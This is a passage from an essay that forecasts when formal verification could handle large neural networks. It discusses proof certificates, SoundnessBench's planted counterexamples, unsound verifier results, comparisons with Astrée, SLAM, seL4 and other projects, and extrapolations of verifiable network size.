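The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers, which are 2 in one case and 1 and 1 in the other. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and redo the arithmetic. This check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the program that found the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

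*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, uses this lemma in a checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou and proves the checker sound. In *TorchLean* (2026), outside solvers produce certificates and Lean checks them. Certificates make the answer trustworthy but do not make the problem smaller, since a proof with a billion cases needs a certificate that covers all of them.

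### Planting errors for verifiers to miss

Without certificates, the best way to find unsound verifiers is to give them false properties that look true. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples.

To plant each counterexample, the researchers chose a random input and a point near the edge of the permitted region around it. They trained the network to give a slightly wrong answer at that point and the right answer at every nearby input that an attack could find. Finally, they discarded any counterexample that much stronger attacks could find. In one of the networks, the planted counterexamples were on average only about 0.00026 from an input with the right answer, although each input number could change by up to 0.5. The benchmark also includes ordinary properties, so a developer cannot assume that every property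 is false.

Three established verifiers reported false proofs. On networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" as many as 10 of the 20 false properties. On vision transformers, the 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of 20. The average-pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean, and auto_LiRPA treated neighbouring windows as if they never overlapped. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases.

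Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would have been unlikely to reveal this bug, because both used the faulty library. In the 2023 competition, Marabou also reported proofs of every property on the vision transformer benchmark, and those results later turned out to be unsound. ACT reported the same result on that benchmark in 2026, which is one more reason to doubt its 200 proofs.

The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 properties of two networks. Vibecheck took part and had no recorded errors there or anywhere else, which is encouraging for a tool written so quickly. But the two networks use only common operations and have no pooling layers, so they could not have exposed the auto_LiRPA bug.

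The competition's penalty of 150 points, against 10 for a correct answer, gives developers a reason to be careful, but it works only when someone finds the error. If a share q of a tool's claimed proofs is false, and the organisers detect a share d of those, the average score per claim is

$$10(1 - qd) - 150qd = 10 - 160qd.$$

If every false proof is detected, a tool gains from guessing only when more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. If half are detected, it gains when more than 7 in 8 are right. An aircraft maker would need much stronger evidence. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* warns that vibe-coded software comes with no evidence suitable for certification under standards such as DO-178C.

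### Whether AI could find the missing mathematics

Vibecheck mostly reused known methods, but AI has also become very good at producing new mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) reports that the manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. A checker would catch a sign error in a step of such a proof, but not in the statement being proved.

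In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems. This matters because new abstract domains require general arguments, and verifiers already find counterexamples well.

An optimist could reasonably expect AI to find new abstract domains. The ellipse in Astrée's filter domain was hard to discover but takes only a few lines of algebra to verify. An AI could try many candidate shapes for attention layers and use Lean to prove that the rules for each are sound. It might also find ways around theorems about the limits of relaxations, as researchers have already done with one such theorem.

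However, a short enough proof may not exist. AI reduces the work of finding a proof but cannot shorten the shortest one. Deciding whether a ReLU network is robust is co-NP-complete, so if NP and co-NP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, some true robustness properties have no short proof in any system. Trained networks may be easier to verify than this worst case, but Gross and colleagues suspected that even their one-layer transformer contained small errors with no short explanation for why they stay small.

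Cheap labour helps far less if proof length grows exponentially than if it grows quadratically. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries run to 180 million lines, roughly 1,100 times the length of seL4's proofs. If proof length grows with the square of the statement's length, as it may for software, a proof 1,100 times as long can cover a statement about 33 times as long. If proof length doubles with each neuron that the verifier has to split, the same increase covers only ten more of those neurons.

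Donaldson thinks AI is good at proofs because writing one resembles programming more than solving a hard search problem. This is plausible for software, where a programmer usually had a reason for each part and the proof can follow those reasons, but nobody wrote the weights of a language model. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), proving a network's properties in a proof assistant is infeasible because networks are massive and have no meaningful subcomponents. The recent work on single neurons casts some doubt on the claim about subcomponents, but nobody has yet used those neuron descriptions to derive bounds on a large model.

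In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes a way to avoid verifying large neural networks directly. Developers would use powerful networks to learn new algorithms and knowledge, have them rewrite what they have learned as formally verified software, and deploy only the software. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to extract a larger share of their knowledge this way. The idea is promising for a task like estimating braking distance, where engineers can state what a correct answer is. For a general assistant, someone would still have to specify what good advice is before verifying the extracted program.

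## How typical Astrée was, and what the wider record forecasts

A forecast based on Astrée alone is biased toward success, because failed projects leave few papers and no product and are easy to overlook. In the late 1970s, for example, researchers at UCLA tried to verify a secure Unix kernel and finished about 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. Donaldson calls the famous successes "islands" in a field with very limited practical impact. Comparing Astrée with other serious attempts to check real software gives a fairer basis for a forecast.

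### What other projects gave up

The closest comparison comes from Airbus, whose engineers also tried model checking on flight-control systems. They wanted to prove that a design meets its requirements, which Astrée does not attempt. *Model Checking Flight Control Systems* (Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues) describes twelve experiments on an A340 computer, of which four failed. Three of the failures involved complicated numerical calculations, a category that includes the digital filters Astrée analyzes using ellipses. On the A400M, a military transport aircraft, engineers checked 135 detailed requirements. Model checking was no better at finding errors than their usual tests and took two to three times as long.

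The best result concerned the A380's ground spoilers, wing panels that must not extend in flight. One version of the design had a flaw that Airbus's early simulations missed and engineers found only later, in tests with real equipment. The model checker found the flaw and a second way to trigger it. Proving the corrected design safe took about 48 hours and required the engineers to supply intermediate facts, which they proved separately. They also restricted the analysis to a few sheets of the design and left out sensor faults and communication between computers. So on similar software from the same company, automatic proof could rule out run-time errors in hundreds of thousands of lines, but could verify a functional requirement only on a small extract.

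Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, whose original engine was called SLAM, comes closer to repeating Astrée's success. It checks device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware, against rules about calling the operating system. One rule requires a driver to release a lock before acquiring it again. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports a run that checked 100 drivers against 80 rules in about 30 hours and gave a definite answer in more than 97% of the 8,000 cases. The largest driver had about 30,000 lines, and SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines. The guarantee also depends on a simplified model of the rest of Windows, which Microsoft's engineers wrote by hand.

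Microsoft could also change the software to suit the verifier. When its engineers designed a newer driver interface, they wrote the rules at the same time and tried to redesign any part whose rules were awkward to express. The verifier failed to reach an answer in 0.04% of checks on drivers that used the new interface, compared with 3.5% for the older one. The new interface is also simpler, so designing for verification may not account for all of the improvement. Still, there is no sign that the redesign sacrificed anything comparable to the accuracy that networks lose in certified training.

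Donaldson's GPUVerify stayed sound by looking only for data races in programs for graphics processors. In 2011, threads in most such programs coordinated only at barriers, where they wait for each other. A race-free program of this kind gives the same result whatever order its threads run in, so GPUVerify had to analyse only one order. It was limited less by program size than by the need to guess loop invariants and by the time a solver took on the resulting formulas, which was sometimes much longer for a simplified version of the same program.

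Other projects also analysed large programs, but gave up precision or soundness. Polyspace, a commercial analyser also based on abstract interpretation, looks for run-time errors in a much wider range of C programs than the family Astrée was built for. General-purpose tools like this can be sound, but they usually raise too many false alarms for a complete proof of a large program. Coverity gives up soundness. AcaWiki's *A few billion lines of code later* explains that it misses real errors and also flags correct code. Facebook made a similar choice with Infer to give developers quick warnings about very large and constantly changing codebases. A clean report from Coverity or Infer is useful evidence that the errors are absent, but not proof.

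The seL4 kernel has a much stronger guarantee, that its C code does what a complete specification says, but people had to write the proof. Donaldson reports 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and left out the code that starts the machine. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), Klein and colleagues put the work at 2.2 person-years for the kernel and 20.5 for the correctness proof. They estimate that a similar new kernel would take eight person-years in all, because much of the original work went into reusable tools.

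CompCert, the verified compiler, has similar proportions. Of its 42,000 lines, about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the programming languages involved, and 32,000 are the proof.

| Project | Property | Size | Time to use | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrée | No run-time errors | 700,000 lines with no alarms | 2 years to the A340 proof | Yes |
| Polyspace | No run-time errors | Varies, with many alarms on large programs | On sale by the early 2000s | Yes |
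| Static Driver Verifier | Drivers call Windows correctly | 30,000 lines | 9 years to routine use on Windows 7 drivers | If the model of Windows is right |
| GPUVerify | No data races | One GPU program at a time | About 3 years to use by a company | Yes |
| Airbus model checking | Design meets a requirement | A few design sheets for the spoilers | Still experimental after four studies | If the stated assumptions hold |
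| Coverity | Finds many kinds of bug | Billions of lines in total | About 2 years from research to a company | No |
| Infer | Finds many kinds of bug | Millions of lines | About 4 years from start-up to Facebook | No |
| seL4 | Code matches its specification | 8,700 lines | 4 years to the full proof | Yes, by hand |
| CompCert | Compilation preserves behaviour | 6,000 lines | Airbus still experimenting in 2015 | Yes, by hand |

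Only Astrée analyzed hundreds of thousands of lines soundly, automatically and precisely, and it checked a narrow property of restricted code. The Static Driver Verifier and GPUVerify worked under similar restrictions on smaller programs. In other projects, verifying a richer property required much smaller programs, a lot of human work, or both, and covering ordinary code at full size meant many false alarms or missed errors.

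A proof that a language model never deceives anyone would have to establish a broad property of a very large program that nobody wrote in a restricted style. None of these nine projects achieved that combination. Even so, the comparison probably makes verification look more successful than it is, because all nine projects were successful enough to be worth writing about.

### When the software keeps changing

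Even a successful proof applies only to the version verified. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued, in a passage that Donaldson quotes, that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification". They thought a determined researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it would stay the same. But people keep modifying real programs, and they saw no reason why verifying the new version should be any easier.

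The record of seL4 partly supports them. The team added reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a call. The change affected less than 5% of the code but broke facts that the proof relied on in many places, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. But according to Klein and colleagues, local optimisations that took about a day to write took one person only two or three days to verify.

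Automatic tools avoid much of this work, since engineers can run them again after each change. Flight-control software is also fairly stable, because Airbus maintains the same aircraft for decades. But automation does not always make verification robust. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon's cloud business that small, seemingly unrelated edits caused code to stop verifying. On one verified system, this delayed releases.

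Language models change much faster than flight software. Developers release new ones every few months. Retraining can change every weight at once, so it is more like adding reply capabilities than making a local optimisation. If a proof takes a year and the developer replaces the model every four months, the finished proof will apply to a model three versions old.

The objection is much weaker if a new model only requires another run of the same verifier. Gross and colleagues came close to this with their small transformers, since an explanation they found by studying one model led to proofs for all 151. But those models shared an architecture and a task, while a new language model may differ from the last one in both design and abilities. AI is getting better at repairing proofs, which should also reduce the work each change requires, at least for ordinary software. A proof about the software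 around a model avoids the problem entirely if it assumes nothing about the model.

### Counting from 1977 or from 2001

A forecast for neural networks can start in 2017, the year of Reluplex, but it isn't obvious which of Astrée's dates this corresponds to.

| Stage | Astrée | If 2017 is like 2001 | If 2017 is like 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1977 | Already available | 2017 |
| Project begins | 2001 | 2017 | 2041 |
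| First proof of a full-size system | 2003 | 2019 | 2043 |
| Commercial product | 2009 | 2025 | 2049 |

The first reading seems natural because network verifiers could borrow a mature theory. It fits small collision-avoidance networks reasonably well, since current tools can prove or disprove all the standard properties of those networks. It has already failed for large language models, for which no one has produced a proof comparable to Astrée's for the A340 flight-control software.

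The second reading is more plausible if large models need a new theory of their own. But there is little reason to expect the same 24-year delay. Astrée needed a customer with an urgent problem and faster computers than existed in 1977, whereas neural network verification has had powerful hardware and an active research community from the start.

The other projects give a better idea of how long development takes once a team has a suitable target. Rajamani, one of SLAM's developers, dates that project to early 2000, and by 2009 Microsoft was using the Static Driver Verifier routinely during Windows 7 development. The seL4 team completed its main proof in about four years, and a company was using GPUVerify after about three. Including Astrée, which took two years to reach the A340 proof, the range is two to nine years.

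Nine years have passed since Reluplex, which is mild evidence that something other than time is holding back proofs about large models. The evidence is only mild because most researchers spent those years on small networks, where progress was possible.

### How fast verifiable networks might grow

We can also extrapolate from the size of the networks. If the size that verifiers can handle grows tenfold every τ years, the time needed to reach a target is

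$$\tau \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{target size}}{\text{current size}}\right).$$

The largest networks in verification experiments grew from about 13,000 parameters in 2017 to 138 million in 2026, an average of tenfold every 2.2 years. Assuming tenfold growth every two years is therefore slightly optimistic compared with the overall record. Assuming tenfold growth every five years covers the case where progress is slower.

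The forecast depends as much on the starting point as on the rate. The networks in the 2026 competition's vision transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters and 3,072 varying inputs. Two other benchmarks include larger transformers, but at most five of their inputs vary. VGG16 is larger still, but its properties are easier to verify than its size suggests. The target is a hypothetical language model with a trillion parameters that reads 100,000 tokens, each represented by 10,000 numbers, so a billion inputs could vary.

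| Measure and starting point | Now | Target | Growth needed | Tenfold every 2 years | Tenfold every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, from vision transformers | 76,000 | 1 trillion | 13 million times | 14 years | 36 years |
| Parameters, from VGG16 | 138 million | 1 trillion | 7,200 times | 8 years | 19 years |
| Inputs, from vision transformers | 3,072 | 1 billion | 330,000 times | 11 years | 28 years |
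| Inputs, from the largest benchmark | 1.2 million | 1 billion | 830 times | 6 years | 15 years |

The vision transformers are a better starting point for a language model, since they use attention and all of their inputs can vary. From there, verifiers would reach a trillion parameters around 2041 at the faster rate and 2062 at the slower one. Both dates assume that language models stay at that size. If they also grow tenfold every five years while the size verifiers can handle grows tenfold every two, closing the gap takes about 24 years instead of 14, and if both grow at the same rate, it never closes.

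Recent competition benchmarks have grown much more slowly than either assumed rate. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) says that networks and specifications became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. But *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) already included VGG16, and no network with a listed size has been larger since. The small transformers appeared in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and are still the same size. The overview tables in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues and the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues list the same size range for each benchmark.

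The transformer benchmark has not grown since 2023, but concluding that verifiers will never reach a trillion parameters would be too pessimistic, because benchmark sizes lag behind what verifiers can do. The organisers reuse old benchmarks, and each benchmark's time limits can total at most six hours for most tasks, which discourages networks that need a day per property. The transformers' designers also kept them small on purpose. Even so, a team that could verify a much larger transformer with thousands of varying inputs would have a good reason to propose one, and no larger version of this benchmark has appeared in the competition for three years.

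The number of varying inputs has grown more. The 2022 report lists up to 95,000 for VGG16, while later reports list about 150,000 for the same benchmark. By 2025 the competition also had an aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs. The maximum therefore grew roughly tenfold in three years (8 to 13 times, depending on which VGG16 figure is used), but it did not grow again in 2026. This trend rests on one benchmark with only six properties, so it could easily be misleading.

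Verifying a language model would also require verifiers to scale in parameters and inputs at once. The aerospace network has 1.2 million inputs but only 1.8 million parameters, and the competition's image-generating networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Verifiers could improve on each measure separately for years and still be unable to handle a network that is large in both.

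### Why properties have no growth rate

We can fit a trend to parameters and inputs because both can be expressed as numbers, but kinds of property have no natural unit. Nobody can say how many times harder it is to verify "never deceives its user" than local robustness, or how much of the gap between them researchers closed last year.

One possible measure is the number of local proofs that a global property would require. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value may change by 1/255 of its range in either direction. Covering the full range of one value takes 128 boxes of that width, so covering every 32-by-32 colour image takes

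$$128^{3072} \approx 10^{6473}$$

boxes. If verifiers could check ten times as many boxes every two years, starting from one, they would need about 13,000 years. The result is absurd because nobody would prove a global property this way. Researchers would look for a shortcut like Feret's ellipse, and past growth in computing speed says little about when someone will find one.

Software verification has a longer record, and there too the number of programs has grown more readily than the range of properties. For the fifteenth annual Competition on Software Verification, held in 2026, Beyer and Strejček report 36,402 tasks on C programs in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, up from 33,353 a year earlier. Each task checks one of six properties, such as that the program has no overflows, has no data races, or eventually stops. Another of the six, that the program never reaches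 a chosen function, is quite flexible because a programmer can write any computable check and call the function when it fails, though the programmer has to know what to check.

The Static Driver Verifier shows that once a suitable kind of specification exists, the number of specifications can grow quickly. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* counts more than 210 rules in the version released with Windows 7 in 2009, and more than 470 by the time the paper was written. Software engineers and interns with no background in formal verification wrote or revised about 150 of the first 210, although a senior manager had once said that writing these rules took a PhD. Rules about what AI agents may do could probably multiply in the same way. But the driver rules all concern how a program uses an interface, and adding more rules of that kind does not help define deception.

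The best example of extending verification to a new kind of property is seL4. After proving that the code matched its specification, the team proved integrity, which limits what each program can change, and confidentiality, which limits what information can reach it. Klein and colleagues report that the two security proofs together took about four person-years, a fifth of the effort for the original correctness proof. The team could work mainly with the short specification and then transfer the results to the C code.

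That is encouraging for systems that already have a verified specification, but a language model has no comparable specification of good behaviour. The seL4 team could draw on decades of research into what integrity and confidentiality mean. Even so, their theorem does not rule out information leaks through timing, because its underlying models do not represent time.

Neural network specifications have developed too, but the competition's standard format has had only one new version since 2021, too few to estimate a rate. More importantly, both versions leave the user to define the property. The dates of 2041 and 2062 are therefore forecasts of when a verifier might handle networks of a given size, not of when it might prove that such a network is honest.
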